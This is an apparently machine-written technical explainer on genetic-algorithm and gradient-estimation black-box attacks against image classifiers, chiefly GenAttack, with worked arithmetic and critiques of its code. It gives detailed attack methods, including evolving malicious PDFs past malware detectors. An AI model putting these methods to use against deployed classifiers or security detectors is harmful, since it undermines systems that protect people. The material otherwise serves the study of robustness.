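# Genetic-Algorithm Score-Based Attacks on Image and Speech Classifiers

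## Score-based attacks and genetic algorithms

A score-based black-box attack makes a classifier give a wrong answer using only the scores the model outputs for inputs the attacker submits. The attacker has neither the model's weights nor its gradients (the derivatives of its output with respect to each input value). A genetic algorithm is one way to choose which inputs to submit. It keeps a set of altered copies of an image or sound clip, scores them, breeds new copies from the better ones, and repeats until the model errs. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced GenAttack, which attacks image classifiers this way.

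### Adversarial examples and the perturbation bound

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a person still recognizes it but a model misclassifies it. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) started from a photograph of a bagel. Inception-v3, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, labelled it "bagel" with 97.0% confidence and gave "grand piano" a score of 0.0006%. After the attack, the picture looked unchanged, but "grand piano" was the top category. Its score was only a little over 0.6%, which was enough because a targeted attack succeeds once the chosen category outscores every other.

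The equivalent in speech is a recording of one spoken word with faint noise added, so that a listener still hears the same word but the recognizer outputs a different one. Digital recordings and images are both lists of numbers, so the same kind of search applies to both.

The size of a perturbation is usually limited by a bound ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value (an L-infinity bound). With pixel values running from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, a pixel value of 0.40 may end anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45. The permitted perturbations fill a box around the original input, with one dimension per input value. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran several evolutionary and related searches against a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. At ε = 0.01 every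 method almost completely failed, while at 0.1 and 0.2 most methods changed the label of most images, so a success rate means little unless ε is also reported. Some attacks measure change differently. ZOO penalizes the Euclidean distance from the original, and the one-pixel attack limits how many pixels change but not by how much.

Let f(x) be the list of scores for input x, one per class. An untargeted attack on an input of true class y looks for an x′ inside the box whose highest-scoring class is any class other than y. A targeted attack needs the highest-scoring class to be t, a label chosen beforehand. The targeted version is much harder, increasingly so as the number of classes grows, because an untargeted attack can aim for whichever wrong class is nearest.

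### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model and can compute exact gradients. The fast gradient sign method, a simple white-box attack, computes the gradient once and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the model's error.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, uses its gradients to run a white-box attack, and hopes that the result also fools the target. In the strictest version, which Chen and colleagues call "no-box", the attacker cannot query the target at all. More commonly, the attacker queries it to label training data for the substitute. Chen and colleagues ran a strong white-box attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner directly on a CIFAR-10 model and succeeded on every image. When they ran it on a substitute and tested the resulting images on the target, 25.3% of untargeted attacks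 and 5.3% of targeted ones worked, although the two models shared the same architecture. Chen and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and their figures don't cover later transfer attacks, but transfer can fail because nothing guarantees that two models err on the same inputs.

In the score-based setting, the attacker submits an input and receives the model's score for each class. Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, note that real services may limit the number of queries or return scores for only the top few classes. Returning only the top scores particularly hinders targeted attacks, because the target class usually starts far outside the top few, which leaves the attacker with no score to improve.

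With decision-only (or "label-only") access, the attacker sees the predicted label but not the scores. Almost every small change to an input leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell which changes are promising. The Boundary Attack addresses this by starting from a heavily distorted input that the model already misclassifies and taking a random walk along the edge of the wrong class. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, a 2017 paper on malicious PDF files, instead constructs a score by counting how many random changes a file needs before a detector's decision changes.

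### How a genetic algorithm searches

A genetic algorithm holds a population of candidates. In an attack, each candidate is the original input plus a different perturbation inside the ε box. One round of scoring and breeding is a generation:

1. The attacker submits every candidate to the model and reduces the returned scores to one number, its fitness. For a targeted attack the simplest fitness is the score of the target class.
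2. Selection picks parents, favouring candidates with higher fitness.
3. Crossover makes a child by taking each input value from one of two parents.
4. Mutation adds random noise to some of the child's values, and the algorithm then cuts back any value that has left the box.
5. Elitism copies the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, so that the best result so far never gets lost.

In an example with four input values and ε = 0.05, one parent has the perturbation (0.02, −0.05, 0.05, 0.01) and the other has (−0.03, 0.05, 0.04, −0.04). A child that inherits its first and third values from the first parent and the rest from the second has (0.02, 0.05, 0.05, −0.04). If mutation adds 0.02 to the third value, the algorithm cuts the resulting 0.07 back to 0.05.

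Breeding a new candidate takes only a little arithmetic, but scoring it takes one query, because the attacker can tell whether a child is better than its parents only by querying the target model. A population of 10 that runs for 500 generations uses 10 queries in the first generation and 9 in each later one (the elite's score is already known, provided the model returns the same scores for the same input), or 4,501 in all. Under a fixed query budget, a larger population means fewer generations. The genetic operators are worth using only if they produce better children per query than some simpler way of proposing changes.

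### Estimating a gradient: ZOO

The main alternative is to estimate the missing gradient from scores. ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, does this one input value at a time. Its loss is the logarithm of the highest score among the other classes minus the logarithm of the target's score, with a floor at zero, so it reaches zero when the target class has the highest score. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class, and without the logarithm the remaining scores barely affect the loss. They add the squared Euclidean distance from the original image to this loss to keep the change small.

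To estimate how the combined loss L responds to input value number i, the attacker raises that value by a small amount h and queries the model, then lowers it by h and queries again. The estimated derivative is

(L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. Each value costs two queries. An input to Inception-v3 is 299 pixels high and 299 wide, with three colour channels, so one full gradient costs 299 × 299 × 3 × 2 = 536,406 queries. Gradient descent may need hundreds of such steps.

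ZOO avoids estimating the full gradient. It picks one value in the image at random, uses two queries to estimate its derivative, and updates that value immediately. In practice, it handles 128 values per iteration to use the graphics processor efficiently. In the untargeted trials on Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues stopped each attack after 1,500 iterations. That allowed 192,000 derivative estimates, fewer than the 268,203 values in one image, and the attack still succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images.

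In those trials ZOO also reduced computation by searching for a perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values and enlarging it to cover the full image. This failed on the bagel image, so Chen and colleagues enlarged the search in stages to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128, and sampled more often from regions where pixels had already changed most. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227. It took 17,403 iterations without the preferential sampling and had not succeeded after 20,000 without the staged enlargement. This test on a single image, chosen for its difficulty, suggests that shrinking the search space mattered more than preferential sampling within it.

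A genetic algorithm compares the scores of several candidates to decide which to breed from, without computing a slope. In some versions, including GenAttack, the size of the fitness gap affects the odds of selection, but even these do not divide a score difference by a distance to get a direction.

Gradient estimation compares the scores of two nearly identical inputs. If the system rounds pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file before classifying them, both inputs will usually round to the same values, return the same scores and give an estimated slope of zero, because neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, some forty times ZOO's h. Candidates in a genetic population differ in many values and by much larger amounts, so rounding is less likely to erase their differences. Alzantot and colleagues base their argument against non-differentiable defenses on this property.

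Ranking uses one query and one fitness score per candidate, which does not show which of the candidate's 268,203 changes helped and which did harm, so a child inherits both. ZOO uses two queries to measure the effect of changing one value. Gradient estimation does not always need two queries per value, however. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose method Alzantot and colleagues treat as parallel work, take differences along random directions that alter every value at once. The figure of 536,406 queries therefore describes the naive method, not gradient estimation in general.

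### Forerunners

Evolutionary search had fooled classifiers before 2018, though not yet with a small perturbation spread over a whole image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random noise instead of a photograph, so they had no original to stay close to and no perturbation limit ε. They used MAP-Elites, which stores the best image found so far for each class, with the network's score for that class as the fitness. The algorithm picks a stored image at random, mutates it, and replaces the stored image of any class for which the mutant scores higher.

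In fewer than 50 generations, every run against a network that reads handwritten digits produced images that people could not recognize but that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The larger ImageNet network was harder to fool. When evolution altered individual pixels, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small networks that generate a picture from pixel coordinates, so that one mutation could alter a whole pattern. Median confidence rose to 88.11% in 5,000 generations. As with ZOO's lower-dimensional perturbations, searching over fewer variables that each affect more of the image worked far better than searching over raw pixels.

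Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, attacked two malware detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, using only the detectors' maliciousness scores. They used genetic programming, a relative of the genetic algorithm that evolves structured objects instead of lists of numbers. The objects were malicious PDF files, which have a tree-like internal structure, and each mutation deleted, inserted or replaced a part of the tree. A perturbation bound is not meaningful for such files, so Xu and colleagues required each altered file to remain malicious, which they checked by opening it in an isolated virtual machine. Files that had lost their malicious behaviour got the lowest possible fitness.

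Xu and colleagues evaded both detectors for all 500 files they tried, using 48 candidates and at most 20 generations per search. They added mutation sequences that had worked on one file to the starting population for later ones, and reran failed searches in a later round with the enlarged stock, so the searches were not independent. The virtual machines took most of the computing time, so queries were not scarce the way they are in an attack on a commercial service. Xu and colleagues also said that hiding the scores, or adding random noise to them, might make their method infeasible, which is the idea behind many randomized defenses.

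The most similar earlier attack to the later image attacks is the one-pixel attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The attack searches by differential evolution, which creates a child by adding the scaled difference between two existing candidates to a third. (The paper prints the formula with a sum, but describes it as the usual one, which takes a difference.) Each child competes only with the parent it would replace, and the fitter one survives. With 400 candidates and up to 100 generations, an attack could use about 40,000 queries; the averages ranged from 12,400 to 25,600, depending on the network.

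The most quoted result is the share of CIFAR-10 images whose classification changes when one pixel is altered. Su and colleagues report an average of 68.36% over three networks, while *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, repeats 70.97% from an earlier version of their work. Both numbers overstate the attack's success. The 68.36% comes from a version of the test set that includes blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged images, and Su and colleagues attacked images in it even if the network had already misclassified them. On the original test set, with correctly classified images only, the rates were 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. On 150 larger ImageNet images, the rate was 16.04%.

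Su and colleagues also tested whether differential evolution outperformed random search. On one network, random one-pixel changes flipped the classification of 49.70% of images, compared with 68.71% for differential evolution. On another, the rates were 15.57% and 63.53%. The size of the gap is uncertain because they describe the random baseline inconsistently, as 100 tries per image in one sentence and as the same 80,000 evaluations as the evolutionary search in another. Their search did not use crossover. Xu and colleagues also left it out of their malware search, because mutation alone succeeded every time, and the MAP-Elites procedure mutates a single parent. These results from before GenAttack showed what mutation and selection could do with a model's scores, but left open whether combining two parents helps.

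## How GenAttack finds an adversarial image

GenAttack makes every new candidate from two parents, unlike the malware search and the MAP-Elites runs. It is a targeted attack and needs a model that returns a score for every class. The attacker supplies the original image, the target class t and the perturbation bound ε, then sets a population size N, a mutation probability ρ, a mutation range α and a selection temperature τ. Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six to balance fast convergence against few queries. Their released code differs from the published algorithm in several places, and its crossover step does nearly the opposite of the printed formula.

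### The first generation

GenAttack creates the six candidates in its first generation by adding random noise to the original image. It draws the noise for each pixel value independently and uniformly from −ε to ε, the range of permitted changes.

The released code starts with less noise, altering each value only with probability ρ. In Alzantot's instructions for the code, ρ is 0.005 for the basic ImageNet attack, so about 99.5% of the values start out identical to the original.

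### Fitness: the log odds of the target class

The attacker submits the six candidates and turns each list of scores into one number:

F(x) = ln f(x)ₜ − ln Σ f(x)ⱼ, with the sum running over every class j except t.

Alzantot and colleagues considered using the target's score alone, but found it more efficient to reward a drop in the other classes' scores as well. They also took logarithms to avoid numerical trouble with very small scores. The reasoning about the other classes needs a qualification. The scores of these classifiers are probabilities that add up to 1, so if the target's score is s, the other classes together always have 1 − s, and the formula reduces to

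F = ln(s / (1 − s)).

The fraction s / (1 − s) is the odds of the target class. It increases with s, so ranking candidates by F or by s gives the same order.

The logarithm widens the gaps between candidates whose target scores are close to zero. Raising the target's score s from 0.0005 to 0.004 adds 2.08 to F, while the same increase of 0.0035 starting from 0.5 adds only 0.014. A targeted attack usually begins with s close to zero, where even an eightfold improvement is tiny in absolute terms, and the logarithm makes such improvements large enough to affect selection.

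The fitness at which the attack succeeds varies. In ZOO's bagel example, "grand piano" was the top class with a little over 0.6%, which corresponds to F ≈ −5.1. When s is above one half, F is positive and the target is certainly the top class.

The published algorithm tests for success only on the elite, the candidate with the highest fitness, so it can miss another candidate that succeeds. Suppose the model gives one candidate a probability of 0.40 for the target class and 0.45 for the original class, and gives another 0.30 for the target and no more than 0.20 for any other class. The algorithm would test only the first, which has the higher fitness but fails, and keep searching even though the second already fools the model. The released code checks all six candidates and stops as soon as any of them succeeds.

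### Selection and elitism

If no candidate has succeeded, GenAttack copies the elite unchanged into the next generation and breeds N − 1 children to fill the other places. It draws the parents at random with a softmax, which turns fitness values into probabilities:

Pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Fⱼ/τ), with the sum running over all N candidates.

A lower temperature τ concentrates the draws on the best candidates. Since exp(F) is the odds of the target class, each candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its odds raised to the power 1/τ. A candidate with twice the odds of another is twice as likely to be drawn at τ = 1 and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely at τ = 0.1.

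Alzantot and colleagues list τ as an input to the published algorithm without giving it a value. In their code, the program that runs the attack sets it to 0.1 by default. The table works through one selection step for six candidates with invented scores.

| Candidate | Target score s | Fitness F | Chance per draw, τ = 1 | Chance per draw, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0040 | −5.52 | 47.1% | 99.9% |
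| 2 | 0.0020 | −6.21 | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.0010 | −6.91 | 11.7% | under 0.001% |
| 4 | 0.0008 | −7.13 | 9.4% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.0005 | −7.60 | 5.9% | under 0.001% |
| 6 | 0.0002 | −8.52 | 2.3% | under 0.001% |

Candidate 1 is the elite and survives unchanged. The five children need ten parent draws, which GenAttack makes independently, so the same candidate can be both parents of a child. At τ = 1 this happens for about 30% of children, and crossover then has no effect because both parents have the same values.

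At τ = 0.1, all ten draws pick candidate 1 about 99% of the time. Every child is then a mutated copy of the elite, so the genetic algorithm just tries five random changes to the best image so far and keeps the best result. The invented scores exaggerate this effect because they span a twentyfold range, and children of the same parents may differ much less. At τ = 0.1, a candidate whose fitness is 0.1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as a parent, but one whose fitness is 0.01 higher is only 1.1 times as likely. So crossover in GenAttack has different parents to combine only when several candidates are almost equally good.

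Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019), part of a library for testing a model's resistance to attack, reimplements GenAttack without the logarithm. Its fitness is the target's score minus the sum of the others, or 2s − 1, which gives candidates 1 and 5 fitness −0.992 and −0.999. At the library's default temperature of 0.3, a draw between these two picks the better one 50.6% of the time, versus 99.9% under the logarithmic fitness. Early in a targeted attack, the version without the logarithm therefore chooses parents almost at random and depends on elitism for its progress.

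### Crossover, and a formula that favours the worse parent

GenAttack builds a child one value at a time. For each value, it copies parent 1 with probability p and parent 2 with probability 1 − p. Alzantot and colleagues print the rule

p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂),

where F₁ and F₂ are the parents' fitness values. If fitness were always positive, the fitter parent would contribute more. Here, fitness is negative for as long as the target's score is below one half.

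Take candidates 1 and 5 from the table as parents. The rule gives candidate 1 a share of

−5.52 / (−5.52 − 7.60) = 0.42.

The better parent supplies 42% of the child's values and the worse one 58%. Both fitness values are negative and their minus signs cancel, so the worse parent, whose fitness is always further from zero, contributes more.

Throughout the basic attack, the crossover formula takes more values from the less fit parent. The classifier already assigns any candidate with positive fitness to the target class, so the search stops before using it as a parent, and GenAttack only applies the formula to negative numbers. The bias toward the less fit parent grows as the attack nears success. If the parents' target scores are 0.4 and 0.2, their fitness values are −0.41 and −1.39, and the fitter parent supplies only 23% of the values.

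Parents with fitness values of opposite sign can be paired only if the search continues past its first success. This can happen against a randomized defense, where Alzantot and colleagues averaged the fitness over repeated queries and required several successes in a row. For example, fitness values of 0.4 and −0.8 give p = 0.4 / (−0.4) = −1 for one parent and 2 for the other, neither of which is a valid probability.

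The code that Alzantot and colleagues released uses a different rule. It weights the parents by their selection probabilities:

p = P₁ / (P₁ + P₂).

Both quantities are positive, so p always lies between 0 and 1 and the better parent always contributes more. For candidates 1 and 5 at τ = 1, the better parent supplies 0.00402 / (0.00402 + 0.00050) = 89% of the values. Huawei's version uses the same rule. The rule also fits how Alzantot and colleagues introduce their formula, with the child taking its values "according to the selection probabilities". The printed formula is therefore most likely a mistake, and the experiments probably used the rule in the code.

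A programmer who followed the printed formula would still get a working attack, because selection would still favour good parents and elitism would still protect the best candidate. But crossover would pull each child towards the worse of its two parents. This pull would be very weak when the parents are almost equally fit, and would make no difference when both are the same candidate. For parents with fitness −5.5 and −5.6, the printed rule gives the better one a 49.5% chance of supplying each pixel value, while the code gives it a 73% chance at τ = 0.1.

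In the code, the temperature affects crossover as well as selection. At τ = 0.1, a child of candidates 1 and 5 would take all but about one in a billion of its values from candidate 1. The code thus suppresses mixing between unequal parents both by rarely pairing them and by taking almost all of the child's values from the better one.

### Mutation and clipping

After crossover, each value in the child mutates with probability ρ, which adds noise drawn uniformly between −αε and αε. The algorithm then clips the child to the box.

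On CIFAR-10, Alzantot and colleagues used ε = 0.05 and kept ρ at 0.05 and α at 1.0 throughout the attack. Under the 89% rule, a child of candidates 1 and 5 takes about 2,732 of its 3,072 values from candidate 1 and the other 340 from candidate 5. About 154 values then receive noise of up to ±0.05. A value at the upper edge of the box, 0.05, stays there about half the times it mutates, because clipping undoes every positive draw.

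The attacker then submits all five children. Suppose the best child gives the target a score of 0.0046. Its fitness is −5.38, which is 0.14 higher than candidate 1's, so it becomes the new elite. If no child scores above candidate 1's 0.004, candidate 1 carries over to the next generation and the five queries produce no improvement.

Alzantot and colleagues' code runs all six images through the model in every generation, including the elite image carried over from the previous one. It does not count the repeat evaluations of the elite, so it reports 5g + 1 queries for g generations.

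Clipping also differs between the paper and the code. The printed algorithm clips each child before storing it, while the code stores the child's noise unclipped and clips only the image it sends to the model. Submitted images therefore stay within the bound, but stored values can fall outside it. With a bound of 0.05, a stored value of 0.09 is submitted as 0.05. If mutations can move it by at most 0.0075, it needs at least six mutations towards zero before the submitted value changes. Some mutations therefore use queries without any chance of changing the outcome.

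Huawei's version limits the noise to ε only in the first generation. In later generations, it keeps pixels within their valid range, but the accumulated noise can exceed ε, so a success rate measured with that code may include images that violate the stated bound.

The example commands in the code's instructions also run the attack with settings that differ from the published ones. Alzantot and colleagues report a population of six and α = 1.0 for both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The commands use a population of four for both datasets, with α = 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for MNIST. For MNIST, they also set ρ to 0.30 instead of 0.05.

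### Evolving the noise on a 96 × 96 grid

An image for Inception-v3 has 268,203 values, nearly ninety times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Genetic algorithms usually need large populations to search that many dimensions. To save queries, Alzantot and colleagues kept only six candidates and reduced the number of values to search, an idea they took from AutoZOOM, a gradient-estimation attack from the same period. ZOO similarly searches for a low-resolution perturbation and enlarges it to fit the image.

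Each candidate is now a grid of noise, 96 values high and 96 wide in each of three colour channels, or 27,648 values in total. Selection, crossover and mutation all work on this grid. To score a candidate, the attacker enlarges the grid to 299 × 299 and adds it to the original image:

x′ = x + S(e),

where e is the grid and S is bilinear resizing. This kind of resizing sets each pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest grid values, with more weight on the closer ones. Along one row, a pixel one third of the way from a grid value of 0.05 to a neighbour of −0.01 gets ⅔ × 0.05 + ⅓ × (−0.01) = 0.03. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so a grid that stays within ±ε gives a full-size perturbation that also stays within ±ε.

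Each grid value influences a patch of pixels, and there are about ten pixels in each channel for every grid value. A single mutation shifts the whole patch in the same direction, and crossover passes on patches instead of isolated pixels. However, because neighbouring pixels must have similar noise, the attack can no longer reach every point in the box. For example, it can't produce noise that alternates from one pixel to the next.

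The printed definition restricts the grid to values from 0 to 1, which, taken literally, would only let the attack brighten pixels. The code uses both positive and negative noise, as the attack requires.

Because the code clips the noise to ε only after enlarging the grid, stored values can exceed ε, which lets the noise change more steeply between neighbouring patches. With ε = 0.05, for example, neighbouring stored values of 0.09 and −0.01 give an average of 0.04 halfway between them. If the code clipped 0.09 to 0.05 before enlarging, the average would be 0.02. The final clipping still keeps every pixel within the bound.

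### Smaller mutations when the search stalls

Large mutations help at the start, when almost any sizeable change might raise the target's score. Later, a child that changes half of its inherited noise is likely to lose much of what earlier generations found. On ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues therefore reduce both mutation settings as the search stalls:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ).

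The counter k starts at zero and goes up by one at each plateau, which is 100 consecutive generations without an improvement in the elite's fitness. The counter never goes down, so the mutations do not grow again when progress resumes.

The range α reaches its minimum after 10 plateaus, since 0.4 × 0.9⁹ = 0.155 and 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.139. The probability ρ reaches its minimum after 16, since 0.5 × 0.9¹⁵ = 0.103 and 0.5 × 0.9¹⁶ = 0.093.

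| Plateaus k | Fewest stalled generations | ρ | α | Grid values mutated per child | Largest noise at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 13,824 | ±0.0200 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 8,163 | ±0.0118 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 4,820 | ±0.0075 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2,765 | ±0.0075 |

Sixteen plateaus take at least 1,600 generations, because each requires 100 consecutive generations without improvement. With six candidates per generation, that is at least 9,600 model evaluations, or 8,000 if the attacker does not score the elite again. A search that improves slightly every 50 generations never completes a plateau, so half of its grid values keep mutating for as long as it runs.

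Alzantot and colleagues' code follows the two formulas but counts plateaus differently. It tracks the smallest gap in the population between the target's score and the highest class score, rather than the elite's fitness. This gap can widen even when fitness improves. If the target's score rises from 0.0005 to 0.004 while the original class's score rises from 0.90 to 0.92, fitness improves by 2.08 but the gap widens from about 0.90 to 0.92, so the code counts the generation as stalled.

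The code also waits longer to declare a plateau when the attack is far from success: 301 stalled generations while the target trails the top class by 0.4 or more, and 101 once the gap is smaller. During the first ten generations, the code does not use the formula for ρ and instead mutates every grid value, which compensates for the sparse noise in its starting population.

In the example in Alzantot's instructions, the attack makes Inception-v3 label a photograph of a squirrel as a parking meter. This takes 11,696 queries with both ImageNet additions and 74,171 without them. The shorter attack ran for 2,339 generations by the 5g + 1 formula. ρ could have reached its floor only if at least 16 × 101 = 1,616 of those generations, or 69%, fell within plateaus. If the target had trailed by 0.4 or more the whole time, the attack would have had room for at most seven plateaus, and ρ could not have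 dropped below 0.24. In an attack of this length, the floor of 0.1 probably has little influence, and the starting values and the rate of decay matter more.

The same arithmetic applies when other researchers reuse the attack with a generation limit. *BreakingBED* (Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues, 2021) ran the attack on compressed ImageNet classifiers with a population of six and adaptive ρ and α, and reported results for up to 1,000 generations. If it kept the original schedule, its attacks could pass through at most ten plateaus, and at least 17% of the grid values in each child were still mutating when the runs ended.

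## What optimization theory predicts for mutation and crossover

Altering thousands of values at once makes sense only if the fitness responds to small changes in a fairly regular way. The simplest assumption is that it responds linearly. Let g be the list of derivatives of the fitness F, one for each input value. Then for a small perturbation δ,

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ is the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all input values. The attacker cannot see g, but the formula still predicts what each step of a genetic search does on average. Alzantot and colleagues give no such analysis. The calculations below on random noise, crossover, clipping and curvature are new derivations from the linear model, not published results. The vertex argument and the runtime theorems come from the works named with them.

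### The best perturbation is a corner of the box

Each term gᵢδᵢ involves only one input value, so each δᵢ can be chosen independently. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives a total gain of ε Σ|gᵢ|. The resulting point is a vertex (corner) of the box, where every value is at one of its two limits.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this sum to explain why adversarial examples exist. With n input values and derivatives of average magnitude m, the gain is εmn. It grows with n while ε stays fixed, so many changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the output.

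*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) checks whether real networks behave this way. They ran projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each, to convergence on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. Most of the final noise sat at +ε or −ε, and they report similar results on ImageNet. The preference for vertices therefore seems to hold even when the gradient changes during the attack.

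At a vertex, the attacker has to guess n signs, as *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) frames the problem. If all the derivatives have the same size m and H signs are wrong, the gain is εm(n − 2H). The gain is zero when half the signs are right and a tenth of its maximum when 55% are right.

### Random noise starts close to zero

The uniform noise with which GenAttack's published algorithm starts has mean zero, so its expected gain is zero, and about half the starting candidates are worse than the original image. The typical size of the gain is its standard deviation. A uniform draw has variance ε²/3, so with equal derivatives the standard deviation is εm√(n/3). Dividing by the maximum, εmn, leaves 1/√(3n). An s × s grid with three colour channels has n = 3s² values, which makes the fraction

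1 / (3s).

This fraction is 1/897 for a full Inception-v3 image (s = 299) and 1/288 for the 96 × 96 grid. The best of six candidates typically achieves about 1.27 times as much, which is under half a percent of the maximum on the grid. The fractions are larger when the derivatives are unequal. For example, they would be about three times as large if only a tenth of the values mattered, and mattered equally.

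Goodfellow and colleagues showed experimentally that random noise rarely points in a damaging direction. Their handwritten-digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of fast-gradient-sign examples at ε = 0.25. Training on such examples cut the error on them to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size instead left the error at 90.4% for uniform noise and 86.2% for ±ε noise.

Starting on the grid helps to the extent that neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives. The fractions for the grid and the full image refer to different maxima, so a grid start is not automatically 3.1 times better. If neighbouring derivatives have the same sign, a smooth perturbation can gain as much as an unrestricted one, and the advantage is real. If the signs vary independently from pixel to pixel, most of the contributions within each patch cancel, the grid's maximum falls by about the same factor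 of 3.1, and random noise on the grid gains no more than random noise on the pixels. Moon and colleagues rely on this local similarity when they search over large blocks of pixels before splitting them.

### Crossover averages the parents

If a child takes each value from parent a with probability p and otherwise from parent b, its expected gain on a linear function is

p (g·a) + (1 − p)(g·b),

the weighted mean of the parents' gains. On average, then, a child is never better than its better parent. The printed GenAttack formula, which favours the worse parent, lowers this mean further.

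The example from the first section has parents (0.02, −0.05, 0.05, 0.01) and (−0.03, 0.05, 0.04, −0.04). If the derivatives are (10, 10, 10, −10), the parents gain 0.1 and 1.0. The child described there, (0.02, 0.05, 0.05, −0.04), gains 1.6, against a maximum of 2.0 at the best vertex. But that child is the best of 16 that are equally likely when p is one half. The average gain of the 16 is 0.55, and only four of them beat the better parent.

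Crossover makes progress because children vary and selection keeps the good ones. The variance of a child's gain is

p(1 − p) Σ gᵢ²(aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

which is zero if the parents are identical and close to zero if p is close to 1, as it is in the released code whenever the parents' fitness differs much.

That variance is large in the first generation. With two independent random parents and p = ½, the children's gains have a standard deviation 0.71 times that of the starting population. Mutation adds only 0.28 times the starting population's standard deviation at GenAttack's initial ImageNet settings and 0.22 times at its CIFAR-10 settings. Crossover should therefore matter most at the start, provided the parents differ. The released code starts from sparse noise, so crossover has less variation to recombine.

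Crossover can only rearrange values already in the population, so it has little left to combine after a few generations, when most candidates descend from the same one or two ancestors. Picking the best of the six initial candidates' random values at every position would give 5/7, or 71%, of the maximum gain, which is more than any search of this kind recovers from them.

### Mutation pulls values away from the edge

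A value well inside the box is equally likely to move up or down when it mutates, so its expected change is zero. For a value already at +ε, clipping cancels the upward mutations, which are half of the total, and the downward ones move it by αε/2 on average. Its average change is therefore αε/4 inward, or 0.005 at the initial ImageNet settings with ε = 0.05.

For a candidate whose values all sit at the limits, one round of mutation removes an expected fraction ρα/4 of its current gain, which is 5% at the initial ImageNet settings and 0.4% at their floor. To improve the candidate, selection must offset this loss using the random differences among five children. With equal derivatives, the best child typically exceeds the children's average by only 0.07% of the maximum gain at the initial settings and 0.013% at the floor. The candidate would therefore stop improving, on average, at about 1.5%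 of the maximum gain at the initial settings, or 3.5% at the floor. On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer values, the corresponding level is about 15%.

These levels are pessimistic, because values further than αε from a limit lose nothing to clipping, and elitism keeps the rare child that does better. The released code also loses less to clipping, because its stored noise can lie well beyond the limit. But the calculation explains why GenAttack's mutation is poorly suited to keeping a perturbation at a vertex once it is near one. Switching a value from +ε to −ε would not have this problem, and Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020) found in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* that attacks restricted to vertices work particularly well.

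### What the runtime theorems say

Runtime theory is the study of how many evaluations an evolutionary algorithm needs on average to find the optimum. The standard example is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which stores a single string of n bits, flips each bit with probability p, and keeps the new string if it is at least as good as the old one. If a 1 means the right sign and a 0 means the wrong one, the objective of a vertex search under the linear model is exactly a linear function of the bits.

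*On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 1998) proves that the algorithm optimizes every linear function in an expected time of order n ln n, and that only mutation rates of order 1/n can ensure this. *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA* (Witt, 2011) sharpens the time to e·n ln n plus a term of order n. It also proves that the best mutation rate p is 1/n, and that the time grows faster than any polynomial if p is much larger than (ln n)/n.

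For the 96 × 96 grid, n is 27,648 and e·n ln n is about 769,000 queries. This is a poor result for a function that really is linear, because an attacker who changed one value at a time and recorded the score differences would know every sign after 27,649 queries. The evolutionary algorithm uses only the comparison between two candidates, not the size of the difference.

GenAttack seems to violate Witt's condition badly. It mutates 13,824 grid values per child at first and 2,765 at the floor, while a rate of (ln n)/n corresponds to about ten. But the theorem concerns the time to reach the exact optimum, and GenAttack stops at the first success. Witt's argument implies that, with s signs wrong, one query fixes at least s/(en) of them on average. The (1+1) algorithm therefore takes roughly 8,000 queries to go from 50% to 55% correct signs. If a tenth of the maximum gain is enough to fool the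 model, that number is on the same scale as the 11,696 queries in the squirrel example, and most of the 769,000 queries go toward fixing signs that the attack doesn't need.

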